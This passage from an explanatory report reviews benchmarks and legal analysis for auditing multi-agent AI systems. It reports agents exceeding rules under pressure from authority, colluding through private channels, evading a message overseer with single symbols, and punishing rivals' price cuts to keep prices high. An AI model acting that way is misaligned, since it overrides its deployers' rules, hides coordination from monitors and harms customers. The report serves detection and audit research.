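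Wu and Gong tested this on 200 invented workflows, 160 with violations and 40 without. Their system had an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for GPT-5.4 judging one action at a time. Without the labels, the score fell to 0.53. A program that flagged every workflow would have scored 0.89, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The reported results imply that the system flagged about a quarter of the lawful workflows, far too many for an ordinary office.

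### MAC-Bench

The largest test of compliance in groups of agents is MAC-Bench, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*. They built it in four steps, using language models for most of the work:

1. A model turned laws and standards into 847 rules that a program can check. The sources include the EU's data protection law and AI Act, China's personal information law and several security standards.
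2. A second model wrote 4,128 scenarios in which following the rules makes the task harder. It added pressure through orders from senior staff, deadlines, personal appeals or vague instructions.
3. A third model built a simulated workplace for each scenario, with databases, files and online services that log every action. Random variations produced more than 20,640 test instances for each model configuration.
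4. An auditor compared the whole trace with the rules that applied. The auditor could be an ordinary program or a model judge.

The auditor gives each rule *r* a value *v*ᵣ of 1 if the trace breaks it and 0 otherwise. Each rule also has a weight *w*ᵣ for its severity. The violation score of a trace is:

V = Σ *w*ᵣ*v*ᵣ / Σ *w*ᵣ

The compliance rate is 1 minus the average of V over all traces. Suppose the consent rule has weight 3 and the review and reporting rules have weight 1 each. If the company had reported the disclosure in time, it would have broken only the consent and review rules, so V would be 4/5 and compliance for that trace would be 20%. A compliance rate of 38.5% therefore doesn't mean 38.5% of runs were lawful. An agent can break a serious rule in every run and still score well if it follows enough other applicable rules.

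Zhao and colleagues also define a "Machiavellian Gap" to identify agents that sacrifice compliance to complete their tasks. It is the absolute difference between the fall in compliance under pressure and the fall in task success. Because it doesn't show which fell more, the measure can't identify these agents on its own. An agent has a gap of 60 if its compliance falls by 60 points while its success holds steady, but also if it keeps every rule and its success falls by 60 points because it refuses most tasks.

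To compare ways of organising agents, they ran GPT-4o in four frameworks under combined pressure from authority and urgency:

| Framework | Organisation | Task success | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent that alternates reasoning and action | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| ChatDev | Agents that debate decisions | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| MetaGPT | Agents with fixed roles and procedures | 91.8% | 65.7% |
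| AutoGen | A hierarchy in which agents delegate work | 96.8% | 38.5% |

### Diffusion of responsibility and other explanations

Zhao and colleagues attribute AutoGen's low compliance to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to be less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In their account, each AutoGen agent concentrates on its own part, such as writing a database query, and none keeps track of the whole policy.

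The table gives this only limited support. ChatDev and MetaGPT also divide work among several agents, and their compliance is much closer to ReAct's than to AutoGen's. Having several agents is therefore not enough to produce the drop. Several other explanations would fit the results:

- **Prompts:** Zhao and colleagues gave all four frameworks the same compliance charter but kept each framework's own instructions. An instruction to debate or follow a procedure might improve compliance whatever the number of agents.
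- **Missing facts:** an agent that writes a query may not know that the data is restricted, as in the Titan example. It would then break the rule even if it felt fully responsible.
- **Obedience:** agents lower in a hierarchy take orders from a coordinator. Pressure from authority was also the most effective kind in MAC-Bench, cutting compliance by an average of 48.8 points across six models.
- **Task success:** AutoGen completed more tasks, and completing a task often required breaking a rule. This can't explain much, since its success rate was only 8.3 points above ReAct's while its compliance was 33.6 points lower.

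Zhao and colleagues also tested 12 models in AutoGen and found compliance rates from 18.2% to 52.1%. They didn't run the other 11 models as single agents, so these rates can't confirm diffusion of responsibility, contrary to their claim. They don't report how often the auditor agreed with human reviewers. The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, came out in 2025.

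A better test would change only what an agent is told about the other agents. The company could give a reviewer the same file and instructions many times, sometimes adding that a second reviewer will also check the file. If the reviewer opened the file less often when told about the second check, that would be evidence of diffusion of responsibility. If the rate stayed the same, the company should look at the prompts or the missing facts instead.

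### Measuring collusion

Agents can also break rules together by coordinating through messages. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this using cooperative tasks with a known best outcome. In one task, agents representing software engineers divide up tickets, and each agent has private information about its own skills and available time. They discuss their plans, then each chooses a ticket. A formula scores the result, so the researchers can calculate the best possible allocation.

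The difference between the best possible team score and the actual one is the team's regret. Each agent also has a regret of its own, which is the most it could have gained by changing only its own choice:

δᵢ = max rᵢ(new choice, others' choices) − rᵢ(actual choices)

Here rᵢ is agent *i*'s reward, and the maximum covers all its possible choices. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret inside it. Suppose A and B secretly cooperate and mislead C and D about which tickets are worth taking:

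| Agent | Actual reward | Best reward with a different choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The average regret is 0.5 inside the coalition and 4 outside it, so the coalition advantage is 3.5. If the best possible team score is 33, the team's regret is 33 − 26 = 7.

This measure detects agents that made a poor choice, perhaps because others misled them, but it can miss agents that had no good choice left. If A and B had simply taken the best tickets first, and duplicate claims carried a penalty, C might have had zero regret despite losing out.

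A separate model judge reads the messages and rates them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion). Combining the two measures gives three types:

| Type | Messages suggest collusion | Actions favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden | No | Yes |
| Attempted | Yes | No |

Hidden collusion is the hardest to prove, because luck or an advantageous role can also favour two agents that never cooperated.

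### Talk and action in 19 models

Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they use it to collude. They compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. In a third set of runs, they also told the pair to maximise its joint reward. Across 19 models, the changes from the public-channel runs were:

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
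|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 models | 15 models |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 models | 15 models |

An increase in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence of collusion, because about half would show some increase by chance. Averaged over all models, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The judge's score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, so the private channel reliably changed what the agents wrote, even though it had no reliable effect on what they did.

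One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant rise in coalition advantage over 50 pairs of runs. Nakamura and colleagues chose it for the longer test because its first result was high, and they treat the finding as exploratory.

Even the change in messages may be partly innocent. In one private message, an agent says which task it is taking and suggests that the two of them avoid duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork. The judge agreed with the consensus of human readers about as well as an individual reader did, but the readers disagreed with one another, especially about whether agents had planned to manipulate others.

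Models with more suspicious messages didn't gain more from their actions. The correlation was −0.24 without the instruction to cooperate and −0.14 with it, and neither was statistically significant. With only 19 models, a modest positive correlation is also possible. These figures compare models with one another, so they don't show whether one model's most suspicious conversations preceded its most harmful actions.

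Reading the private messages did help when the pair had instructions to collude. In 40 pairs of runs, a monitor posted any suspicious private messages on the public channel, and average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Companies should also watch agents that control something the others need. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their goals more reliably than those without it.

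### Unknown coalitions

These calculations assume that the auditor already knows who belongs to the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues knew because they had created the private channel and chosen its members. In a real log, identifying the members may be the main task. Five agents can form 25 different coalitions of two to four members, and 20 agents can form more than a million coalitions of two to 19.

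An auditor who calculated every group's advantage and accused the group with the largest one would often accuse innocent agents, because some group always comes out highest. It is safer to use independent evidence, such as a private channel, to choose a suspect group, and then test whether that group gains an advantage in new runs. Private channels also appear outside experiments. Nakamura and colleagues cite the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

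### Collusion in simulated auctions

Agents in a market have no shared goal to compare with the result, so researchers often look at prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, agents could offer to trade one lot, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.

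With GPT-4.1 as the sellers, the results were:

| Condition | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers cannot message one another | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can message | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could message one another coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they earned less in total, probably because their high asking prices led to fewer trades. But the profit figures are uncertain, and the confidence intervals for the first two conditions overlap widely.

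The overseer read the sellers' messages and limited each message to five characters after clear signs of collusion. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, apparently to suggest a price change. Pressure from the CEO overcame the overseer's effect on prices. But the CEO wrote that management was tracking each seller's average price and would decommission agents without healthy margins, so each seller had a reason to keep its price high even if no other seller did.

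Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, so a price of $96 is not by itself evidence of collusion. The stronger evidence is the messages and reasoning in which sellers discussed coordinating. The study used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind current models.

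### Do agents punish price cuts?

A cartel is a group of competitors that keep prices high and share the profits. Each member could earn more by undercutting the others, so a cartel usually needs some way to punish members that do. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment directly:

1. They copy a running market with two sellers, including the agents' histories and the random numbers that will affect later choices.
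2. In one copy, they force a seller to cut its price for one period, usually by 10%.
3. They let both copies continue and compare the other seller's prices.
4. They calculate whether the price cut increased the first seller's total profit over the following periods.

If both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63, a rival that also moves to 1.63 has matched the cut. A smaller response proves little, because even a seller that maximizes only its current profit would follow roughly a third of the cut. Tran and Yu call a pair's high prices enforced if the rival follows more of the cut than that and the seller that made the cut loses money by it.

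They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in two ways. One version learned against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that often undercut it. They then paired each version with a copy of itself. The table compares these pairs with the untrained model and GPT-5.2, giving the first training run for each trained version:

| Sellers | Profit compared with normal competition | Response to a 10% cut | Does undercutting pay? |
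|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-0.6B | 0.13 times | None | Yes |
| Trained against a copying rival | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
| Trained against an undercutting rival | 1.49 times | Full match | No |
| GPT-5.2, with instructions only | 1.14 times | Full match | Unclear |

The two trained pairs charged almost the same prices and made almost the same profit, but only one pair punished a forced price cut. Without that cut, their records would look alike. Punishment appeared in only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

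High prices alone therefore don't prove collusion. The untrained model's prices were high because it was bad at setting them. It ignored its rival and charged far more than a monopolist would, which hurt its own profits. The pair that learned against a copying rival kept prices high because each seller had learned not to undercut, although neither would have punished the other for it.

Ordinary prices don't rule out collusion either. GPT-5.2 matched price cuts but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. Agents may try to collude and fail, or be ready to punish a rival without ever sustaining high prices.

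Messages are also unreliable evidence. Pricing agents built on open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. In a separate trading market, 79% to 84% of Qwen3-8B's messages proposed acting together, yet no agent punished a rival that stopped cooperating. An auditor who read only the messages would have classified attempted collusion as direct collusion.

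The test requires a copy of the market and the agents, which an outside investigator may not have. A one-period price cut also won't reveal an agent that punishes only repeated undercutting. Liability under competition law generally depends on whether firms made an agreement, not on whether their agents punish undercutting. Customers pay the same high price whether or not anyone enforces it, so a price cap would treat both trained pairs alike.

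The test's main advantage for attribution is that it examines one agent at a time. When Tran and Yu paired a seller that punishes price cuts with one that doesn't, the test identified the punisher. This result doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the sellers, since the other one also kept its price high and shared the profits.

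## Classifying a violation under the law

Two pairs of sellers can charge the same high prices, with only one pair breaking the law, because legal rules define a breach by more than its effects. A legal rule consists of elements, which are conditions that must all hold before it applies. Classifying a violation means matching the facts in a trace to these elements:

- **Addressee:** whom the rule binds.
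- **Conduct:** the act or omission it covers.
- **Mental state:** what the addressee must have known or intended, if anything.
- **Exceptions:** circumstances that make the conduct lawful.
- **Jurisdiction:** the places and people the rule covers.

The three rules in the customer-list case are the company's own, so breaking them doesn't necessarily break the law.

### The customer list under EU data-protection law

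The EU's main data-protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Suppose the company is based in the EU. The elements then look like this:

| Element | Question under the GDPR | Customer-list case |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Who decides why and how to use the data? | The company. The mailer is software and has no duties of its own |
| Conduct | Did the company process personal data? | Yes, sending a record is processing |
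| Mental state | Does the breach require intent or knowledge? | No, although fault matters when an authority considers a fine |
| Exceptions | Did the company have a lawful basis other than consent? | The log doesn't show |
| Jurisdiction | Is the company based in the EU, or does it serve people there? | Yes, by assumption |

The classification depends on the fourth row. Consent is only one of six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. If the partner firm delivers goods that these customers ordered, the company may need to share their addresses to fulfil its contracts. The mailing could then be lawful for all 5,000 customers, even though it broke the consent rule for 400 of them. If the partner wants the list for advertising, sharing it would be much harder to justify. Event 1 records only a request for "a customer list for a partner firm", so the log lacks the most important fact, which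 is why the partner wanted the list.

The purpose also affects whether disclosing the other 4,600 customers' addresses was lawful. Consent under the GDPR is for a specific purpose, and a customer who agreed to receive the company's newsletter has not agreed to let the company share their address. The number of unlawful disclosures could therefore be from zero to 5,000.

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, turn part of this analysis into an automatic check. Their system, C-Trace, labels each event with the kinds of data it involves and the purposes it serves. It then applies four rules, covering consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure. The consent rule has this form:

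processes(e, c) ∧ π ∉ LegInt → an earlier event recorded consent for π

Here e is an event, c is a kind of data, such as an email address, and π is a purpose of the event. LegInt is a list of purposes that count as legitimate interests, another of the lawful bases in Article 6. In the main example, a shop's agent may look up a customer's order without consent because customer support is on the list. It may send a marketing email only if the shop's own opt-in system has recorded consent, and a customer's claim to have already consented is not enough.

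Under the GDPR, a company that relies on legitimate interests has to weigh them against the rights of the people concerned. Whoever puts a purpose on C-Trace's list makes this legal judgment in advance, and the list doesn't show it. The formula also doesn't specify whose consent the system must have recorded. This omission doesn't matter in a chat with one customer, but the company would need a separate check for each of the 5,000 records.

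In tests on four simulated services, C-Trace stopped every attempt to provoke a violation when its labels were correct. When 10% of the labels were wrong, at most 12% of the attacks succeeded, and C-Trace wrongly flagged at most 16% of harmless cases.

### One trace, several categories

The same mailing could fall under several legal categories, each of which depends on a different missing fact:

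| Possible category | Evidence in the log | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Processing without a lawful basis | Events 2 and 7 | Whether a basis other than consent applied |
| Use for an incompatible purpose | Events 1 and 7 | Why the company originally collected the data |
| Disclosure of more data than necessary | The columns of the file | What the partner firm needed |
| Failure to notify the authority of a breach | Event 7 and the absence of a report | When the company became aware of the breach |
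| Exchange of sensitive information with a competitor | Event 7 | Whether the partner firm is a competitor |

A violation can fall into more than one of these categories. Getting consent from all 5,000 customers would not help if the file also contained dates of birth that the partner had no use for. A classifier that returns only the most likely category would therefore omit information the company needs.

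The company's reporting rule counts 72 hours from the disclosure, but the notification duty in Article 33 of the GDPR counts them from when the company becomes aware of the breach. Article 33 also doesn't require a report if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A lawyer might argue that Article 33 doesn't apply at all, because the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, and this mailing was ordered and had two approvals.

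The table has no row for the review rule because the GDPR doesn't require a reviewing agent to open a file. But the two careless approvals could still be evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

### Agreement or parallel conduct

Competition law is the hardest case because identical prices can be lawful or unlawful depending on how firms arrived at them. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between firms that restrict competition, as well as concerted practices, in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Parallel conduct, where each firm watches the market and makes its own decisions, is lawful. According to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' conduct but may not have direct or indirect contact that is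 likely to influence a competitor's strategy.

For agents, the evidence might look like this:

| Category | Evidence in the logs |
|---|---|
| Agreement | One firm's agent proposes a price and a rival's agent accepts |
| Concerted practice | One firm's agent sends its pricing plans to a rival's agent, which receives them and keeps trading |
| Parallel conduct | Each agent's inputs contain only public prices and its own firm's data |

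The European Commission explains in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that if a firm receives a rival's confidential plans and stays in the market, authorities may presume that it uses them. The firm can avoid the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the exchange or by reporting it. It can also show that it never received the message or never looked at it, a defence the EU's Court of Justice accepted in Eturas, a 2016 case about an online travel-booking system. When the recipient is an agent, this defence depends on the log. The firm can hardly claim that nobody looked at the message if it was in the text of the model call, but it would have a good defence if the surrounding software had filtered the message out.

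An agent could also do the distancing, for example by objecting to the message, ending the conversation and alerting a person. According to the Commission, distancing depends on how the other participants understood the objection, so a note in the agent's private reasoning would not be enough.

The results of these tests can be at odds with economic harm. In simulated auctions run by Agrawal and colleagues, sellers that could message one another earned less than those that couldn't. If the sellers had belonged to rival firms, their messages about asking prices would probably still have been unlawful. The Commission regards exchanges about future prices as likely to restrict competition "by object", which means authorities don't have to prove that they had an effect. Two sellers that never communicate but punish each other's price cuts, as one of Tran and Yu's trained pairs did, may be acting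 lawfully even though their customers pay more.

The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) likewise says that a worse market outcome from pricing algorithms does not establish an infringement without some additional behaviour. It adds that nobody knows what standard the authorities would use to separate lawful from unlawful parallel conduct by more advanced tools. *Institutional AI* also notes that algorithms make it harder to distinguish parallel conduct from agreement on the evidence.

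The Commission considers it legal to feed public data into a pricing algorithm. But competitors that give confidential data to the same pricing tool could be colluding even if they never contact one another. A firm that supplied such data may be liable if it accepted a reasonably foreseeable risk that the tool's provider would pass the data on. The provider may be liable too. Investigators therefore need to know where an agent's inputs came from as well as whom it messaged.

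It is still unclear how often agents will coordinate silently. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. The July 2026 *AI agents* opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports concerns that collusion could become a real problem if shopping agents begin to negotiate prices. Unlike silent coordination, negotiation would leave messages for investigators to read.

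### Intent and knowledge when the actor is a program

Some rules depend on what someone knew or intended. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. European competition law avoids part of this problem by looking at the firm instead. Dechert's *New EU Guidelines* explains that a company keeps "direction or control" over an algorithm that sets its prices, and is as responsible for what it does through that algorithm as for the conduct of its staff.

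Establishing whose conduct a violation was does not always establish what the firm knew. If the rule depends on what the firm could have foreseen, the best evidence is outside the agents' trace, including the instructions employees wrote, the results of tests before deployment and the alarms people received. If a firm's own tests had shown its pricing agent contacting rivals, the firm would struggle to argue that the next contact was unforeseeable.

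An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that it is not reliable enough to prove collusion, and that agents can obscure the intent of the firms that deploy them. For instance, a manager who hopes for high prices can tell an agent to maximise profit, without mentioning competitors. The paper proposes that agents pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. Tran and Yu's forced price cut could be one of these tests, although it can't reveal what the agent's owner intended.

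The customer-list case raises a similar problem about what counts as a company's knowledge. The data agent wrote its warning at 14:02, but no person read it. If information that reaches a company's agents counts as known to the company, it knew about the missing consent before the mailing, and the 72 hours began at once. If only a person's knowledge counts, the 72 hours might not begin for months, and a company could postpone its duty by not reading its alarms. It would probably be more sensible to start the 72 hours when a reasonably run monitoring system would have alerted somebody, but that is for courts and regulators to decide.

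### Where the categories come from

Traditionally, experts read the law and write a list of categories or questions, and many compliance tools still work this way. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined twelve public tools for the EU's AI Act, which restricts certain uses of AI, and most were questionnaires. These questionnaires classify a system from its owner's answers, so they can't detect when an agent behaves differently from what the owner described.

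An alternative is to encode the law in a machine-readable format such as LegalRuleML, published by the standards organisation OASIS. Each rule can link to the passage it represents and record its jurisdiction, the dates when it is in force and the rules that override it. The format can also store several readings of the same passage. If lawyers disagreed about whether a pre-ticked box counts as consent, the company could keep both readings and see which verdicts depend on the disagreement.

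Somebody still has to translate the law into such a format. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had language models draft formal rules, facts and test scenarios from the GDPR, then had human reviewers check whether the drafts were logically and legally correct. They concluded that this review was essential, especially for provisions that depend on context.

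A model can also answer narrow questions while ordinary code combines the answers, much as TRAC separates labelling from checking the order of events. *ContextLens* (2026) does this for the GDPR and the AI Act. For the GDPR, it checks the sub-rules within each group of provisions, then lets groups with higher precedence override lower ones. A wrong verdict can therefore be traced to a particular answer. Its GDPR test set contains 478 prohibited cases and 150 permitted ones, so a program that prohibited everything would be right 76% of the time.

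### FinGuard

When a field has thousands of regulations, experts may not have time to write the categories by hand. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, derived theirs from 3,120 Chinese financial regulatory documents:

1. A language model extracted specific points from each document, such as prohibited acts and examples of violations.
2. A clustering program grouped similar points, and the groups became draft categories.
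3. Three senior financial experts resolved overlaps, such as the one between illegal fundraising and unauthorised investment advice, and added categories that the program had missed.

The result was 11 top-level categories, such as money laundering and consumer rights violations, with 35 subcategories. Dou and colleagues then used language models to generate questions and answers about each subcategory. Many questions came in pairs with similar wording but opposite intent, such as how to fabricate financial statements and how to identify fabricated ones.

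For the test set, three financial experts labelled 1,050 pairs of questions and answers independently. They agreed on 86.9% of the labels at first. After discussion they changed 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs that they couldn't agree on. Dou and colleagues used other examples to train FinGuard, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and compared it with general models and a model trained for general safety. The scores are F1 × 100:

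| Model | Users' questions | Assistants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinGuard's starting point | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Flagging everything | 84.3 | 47.2 |

The last row follows from the makeup of the test set, in which 72.9% of the questions and 30.9% of the answers were non-compliant. Flagging every question would have beaten every general model and come within six points of FinGuard. The result on answers is much stronger evidence that the training worked, although FinGuard had the advantage of learning from examples generated by the same process as the test set.

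Dou and colleagues also report that violations of clear procedural rules were easier to detect than those that depend on intent. FinGuard scored 96.3 on data-security questions and 82.1 on corruption questions. However, 95.5% of the data-security questions were violations, compared with 61% of the corruption questions, so flagging every question as a violation would have scored 97.7 and 75.8. The difference in FinGuard's scores may therefore be due more to the makeup of the test set than to the difficulty of judging intent.

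FinGuard's categories describe topics rather than complete legal rules. A customer's question about how to avoid a reporting threshold belongs in the money-laundering category, although asking it is not itself money laundering. The label identifies a conversation that deserves attention, but doesn't establish who acted, with what intent, or under which country's law.

### CompliBench: naming the rule that an agent broke

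A compliance monitor that correctly detects a violation can still mislead a company by naming the wrong rule. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on 318 simulated customer-service conversations from an airline, a healthcare provider and an insurer. At each turn, the judge had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it.

To create violations with known labels, Yang and colleagues secretly changed some of the agent's guidelines and recorded which changed guideline it followed at each turn. They preferred changes that led to violations another model judge had missed, so the test is harder than an ordinary sample of conversations. These are the ranges across the three businesses:

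| Judge | Compliant turns with the right guideline and verdict | Violating turns flagged | Conversations with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B with special training | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The conversations averaged about 17 turns. A judge that was right on 92% of turns, with independent errors, would get only a quarter of such conversations entirely right. Gemini 3 Pro did about twice as well, so its errors probably clustered in the difficult conversations. Special training raised the share of conversations that Qwen3-8B got entirely right from below 2% to between 39% and 51%. All these models are now well behind the best available.

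GPT-5's most common error was choosing the wrong guideline. This made up 57% of its mistakes on compliant turns and 70% on violating ones. Some of these mistakes were harmless, as when an agent transferred a caller to a human and said goodbye politely, and GPT-5 correctly found no violation but cited the guideline on transfers instead of the one on ending calls. On violating turns, the same error could make GPT-5 miss the breach, because conduct that broke one guideline looked like compliance with another. A judge might similarly read event 3 as a prompt order to the mailer and never consider the missing warning.

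In the column for violating turns, any alarm counts as correct, even one that names the wrong guideline, so that column measures detection. Only the last column fully tests classification. The guidelines are also company instructions, which are simpler than statutes with exceptions and with elements that depend on facts outside the conversation.

### Testing agents against EU law

Two projects have tested whether agents break actual laws, which makes the graders' interpretation of those laws crucial. (MAC-Bench also drew its rules from statutes, but it reports a weighted compliance score instead of findings under particular articles.)

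Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 ordinary requests for *EU-Agent-Bench* and used a model to expand them to 600. The requests cover data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. A program checks whether the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool are illegal. In one example, an insurance agent has to summarise a video of an accident, and switching on voice detection counts as unlawful processing of personal data. Across seven models, the share of runs without an illegal setting ranged from 38% to 55%. Giving one model the text of the relevant laws made almost no difference.

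Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge setting aside justifications such as legitimate interest and contractual necessity. An insurer investigating a claim may well have such a justification, so many of their "illegal" runs could be lawful. They also treat frequent tracking of competitors' prices as algorithmic collusion, which conflicts with the Commission's view that firms may feed public data into pricing software. Their rubric cites legislation throughout, but the main text mentions no review by lawyers.

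Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* introduces LARA, which tests agents in longer simulations. Four of its ten scenarios are based on the GDPR and six on the AI Act, and in each one the agent can reach its goal only by breaking a particular provision. Another model plays the user and pressures the agent. Three model judges read the conversation alongside the text of the law and decide whether the agent complied. In more than 3,000 runs, the twelve models' average compliance rates ranged from 7% to 54%, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest.

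Aithos acknowledges that these rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. Nobody told the agents to obey the law, and the model playing the user could read their private reasoning to find better ways of pressuring them.

LARA had more legal review than EU-Agent-Bench. A team that included lawyers reviewed the judges' verdicts, corrected them where necessary, and agreed with 96.7%. This suggests the judges made few obvious mistakes, but the team saw the verdicts first, and people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Most of the verdicts also found violations, which makes high agreement easier to reach. A better check would have lawyers label a sample of conversations without seeing the judges' verdicts.

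Aithos's legal classification is open to question in two of the scenarios. In one, an agent persuades a confused elderly customer to buy an upgrade that costs €13 extra. Aithos classifies this as exploitation of a vulnerable person, but that ban applies only if the conduct causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and it isn't obvious that €13 qualifies. In the other, a team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement, which the agent infers from workplace communications. Aithos counted every run as a violation of the ban on inferring emotions at work. Yet the AI Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces or voices, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply the same limit to this ban. If the communications were ordinary text, the correct violation rate for this scenario could be 0% rather than 100%.

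Lawyers disagree with one another too. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training judged whether excerpts from technical documentation complied with the AI Act. Three of them read each excerpt, and their agreement was only moderate, which the paper attributes to the subjectivity of legal judgments. A benchmark that gives every case a single correct label therefore overstates how settled the law is.

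### Legal findings or leads for a lawyer

Aithos describes its results as agents breaking EU law, while Lichkovski and colleagues call theirs a preliminary assessment of a tendency towards potentially illegal behaviour. This difference in wording reflects a dispute about whether an automated label can ever count as a legal finding.

The best argument that a program can classify violations starts with simple cases. If an agent sends a marketing email to someone with no entry in the consent database, a lawyer would check the same email and database as the program, and would normally reach the same conclusion. The program can check every email, while no company could afford to have lawyers read them all. It also treats identical cases identically, which the disagreement in *AIReg-Bench* suggests lawyers would not do. If the company waited for a lawyer's opinion before stopping a mailing, the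 data would already have been sent.

The argument against automated classification is that a trace seldom contains evidence on every element of a legal rule. The customer-list log can't show whether the partner firm needed the addresses to deliver orders, or whether it competes with the company. Weighing legitimate interests or deciding whether harm is significant requires a judgment that somebody can challenge. In competition cases, the Commission requires a case-by-case analysis of each participant's role. Only an authority or a court can make a binding finding, and the company has a right to respond first. The doubtful labels in EU-Agent-Bench and LARA also show that a wrong interpretation in the grader affects every run.

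The second argument is stronger for anything that leads to an accusation or a penalty. But stopping an email for an hour requires only a good enough reason to suspect a breach, not a legal finding, so automated labels are often sufficient for that. The wording of the labels also matters, because a company whose log contains the label "unlawful disclosure" will struggle to claim later that it was unaware of a breach, even if the label was wrong.

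A more useful label would list the elements separately. For event 7, it could mark the disclosure and the missing consent as established by the log, the jurisdiction as taken from the company's settings, and the lawful basis as unknown. A lawyer could then start by asking why the partner firm wanted the list, without rereading the whole trace.

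## Measuring an agent's causal responsibility and blame

A complete legal classification of event 7 would still not determine how much each agent contributed to it. The coordinator dropped the warning, both reviewers approved a file they hadn't opened, and the mailer sent it without checking consent. Researchers have several methods for quantifying such contributions, which give different results because they measure different things.

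### The but-for test

The simplest method, which courts also use, asks whether the breach would have happened but for an agent's conduct. To apply it, the company has to decide what each agent should have done instead. Suppose these were their duties:

- The coordinator passes on any warning attached to a file.
- Each reviewer opens the file and refuses it if consent is missing.
- The mailer checks consent before sending anything.

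The company's three rules don't include the first duty, so this example adds it. Suppose also that the 400 records would have stayed in the company if the coordinator, the mailer, or both reviewers had done their duty.

The but-for test finds that the coordinator and the mailer each caused the breach but neither reviewer did, because either reviewer's approval would have been enough without the other's. This result is perverse because a careless reviewer would have counted as a cause if the other reviewer had been careful, but doesn't when both are careless.

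The test also fails when one cause produces the outcome before another can. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the test implies that her throw didn't break it.

### Structural causal models and actual causes

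A structural causal model represents events as variables, with equations that give the value of one variable from the values of others. Factors outside the model, such as the agents' prompts, fix the rest. In the customer-list case, let C, M, R₁ and R₂ stand for the coordinator, the mailer and the two reviewers. Each is 1 if the agent acted as the log shows and 0 if it did its duty. Then:

breach = C ∧ M ∧ (R₁ ∨ R₂)

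All four variables are 1, so the breach happened. To find out what would have happened otherwise, an analyst sets a variable to 0 and recalculates everything that depends on it.

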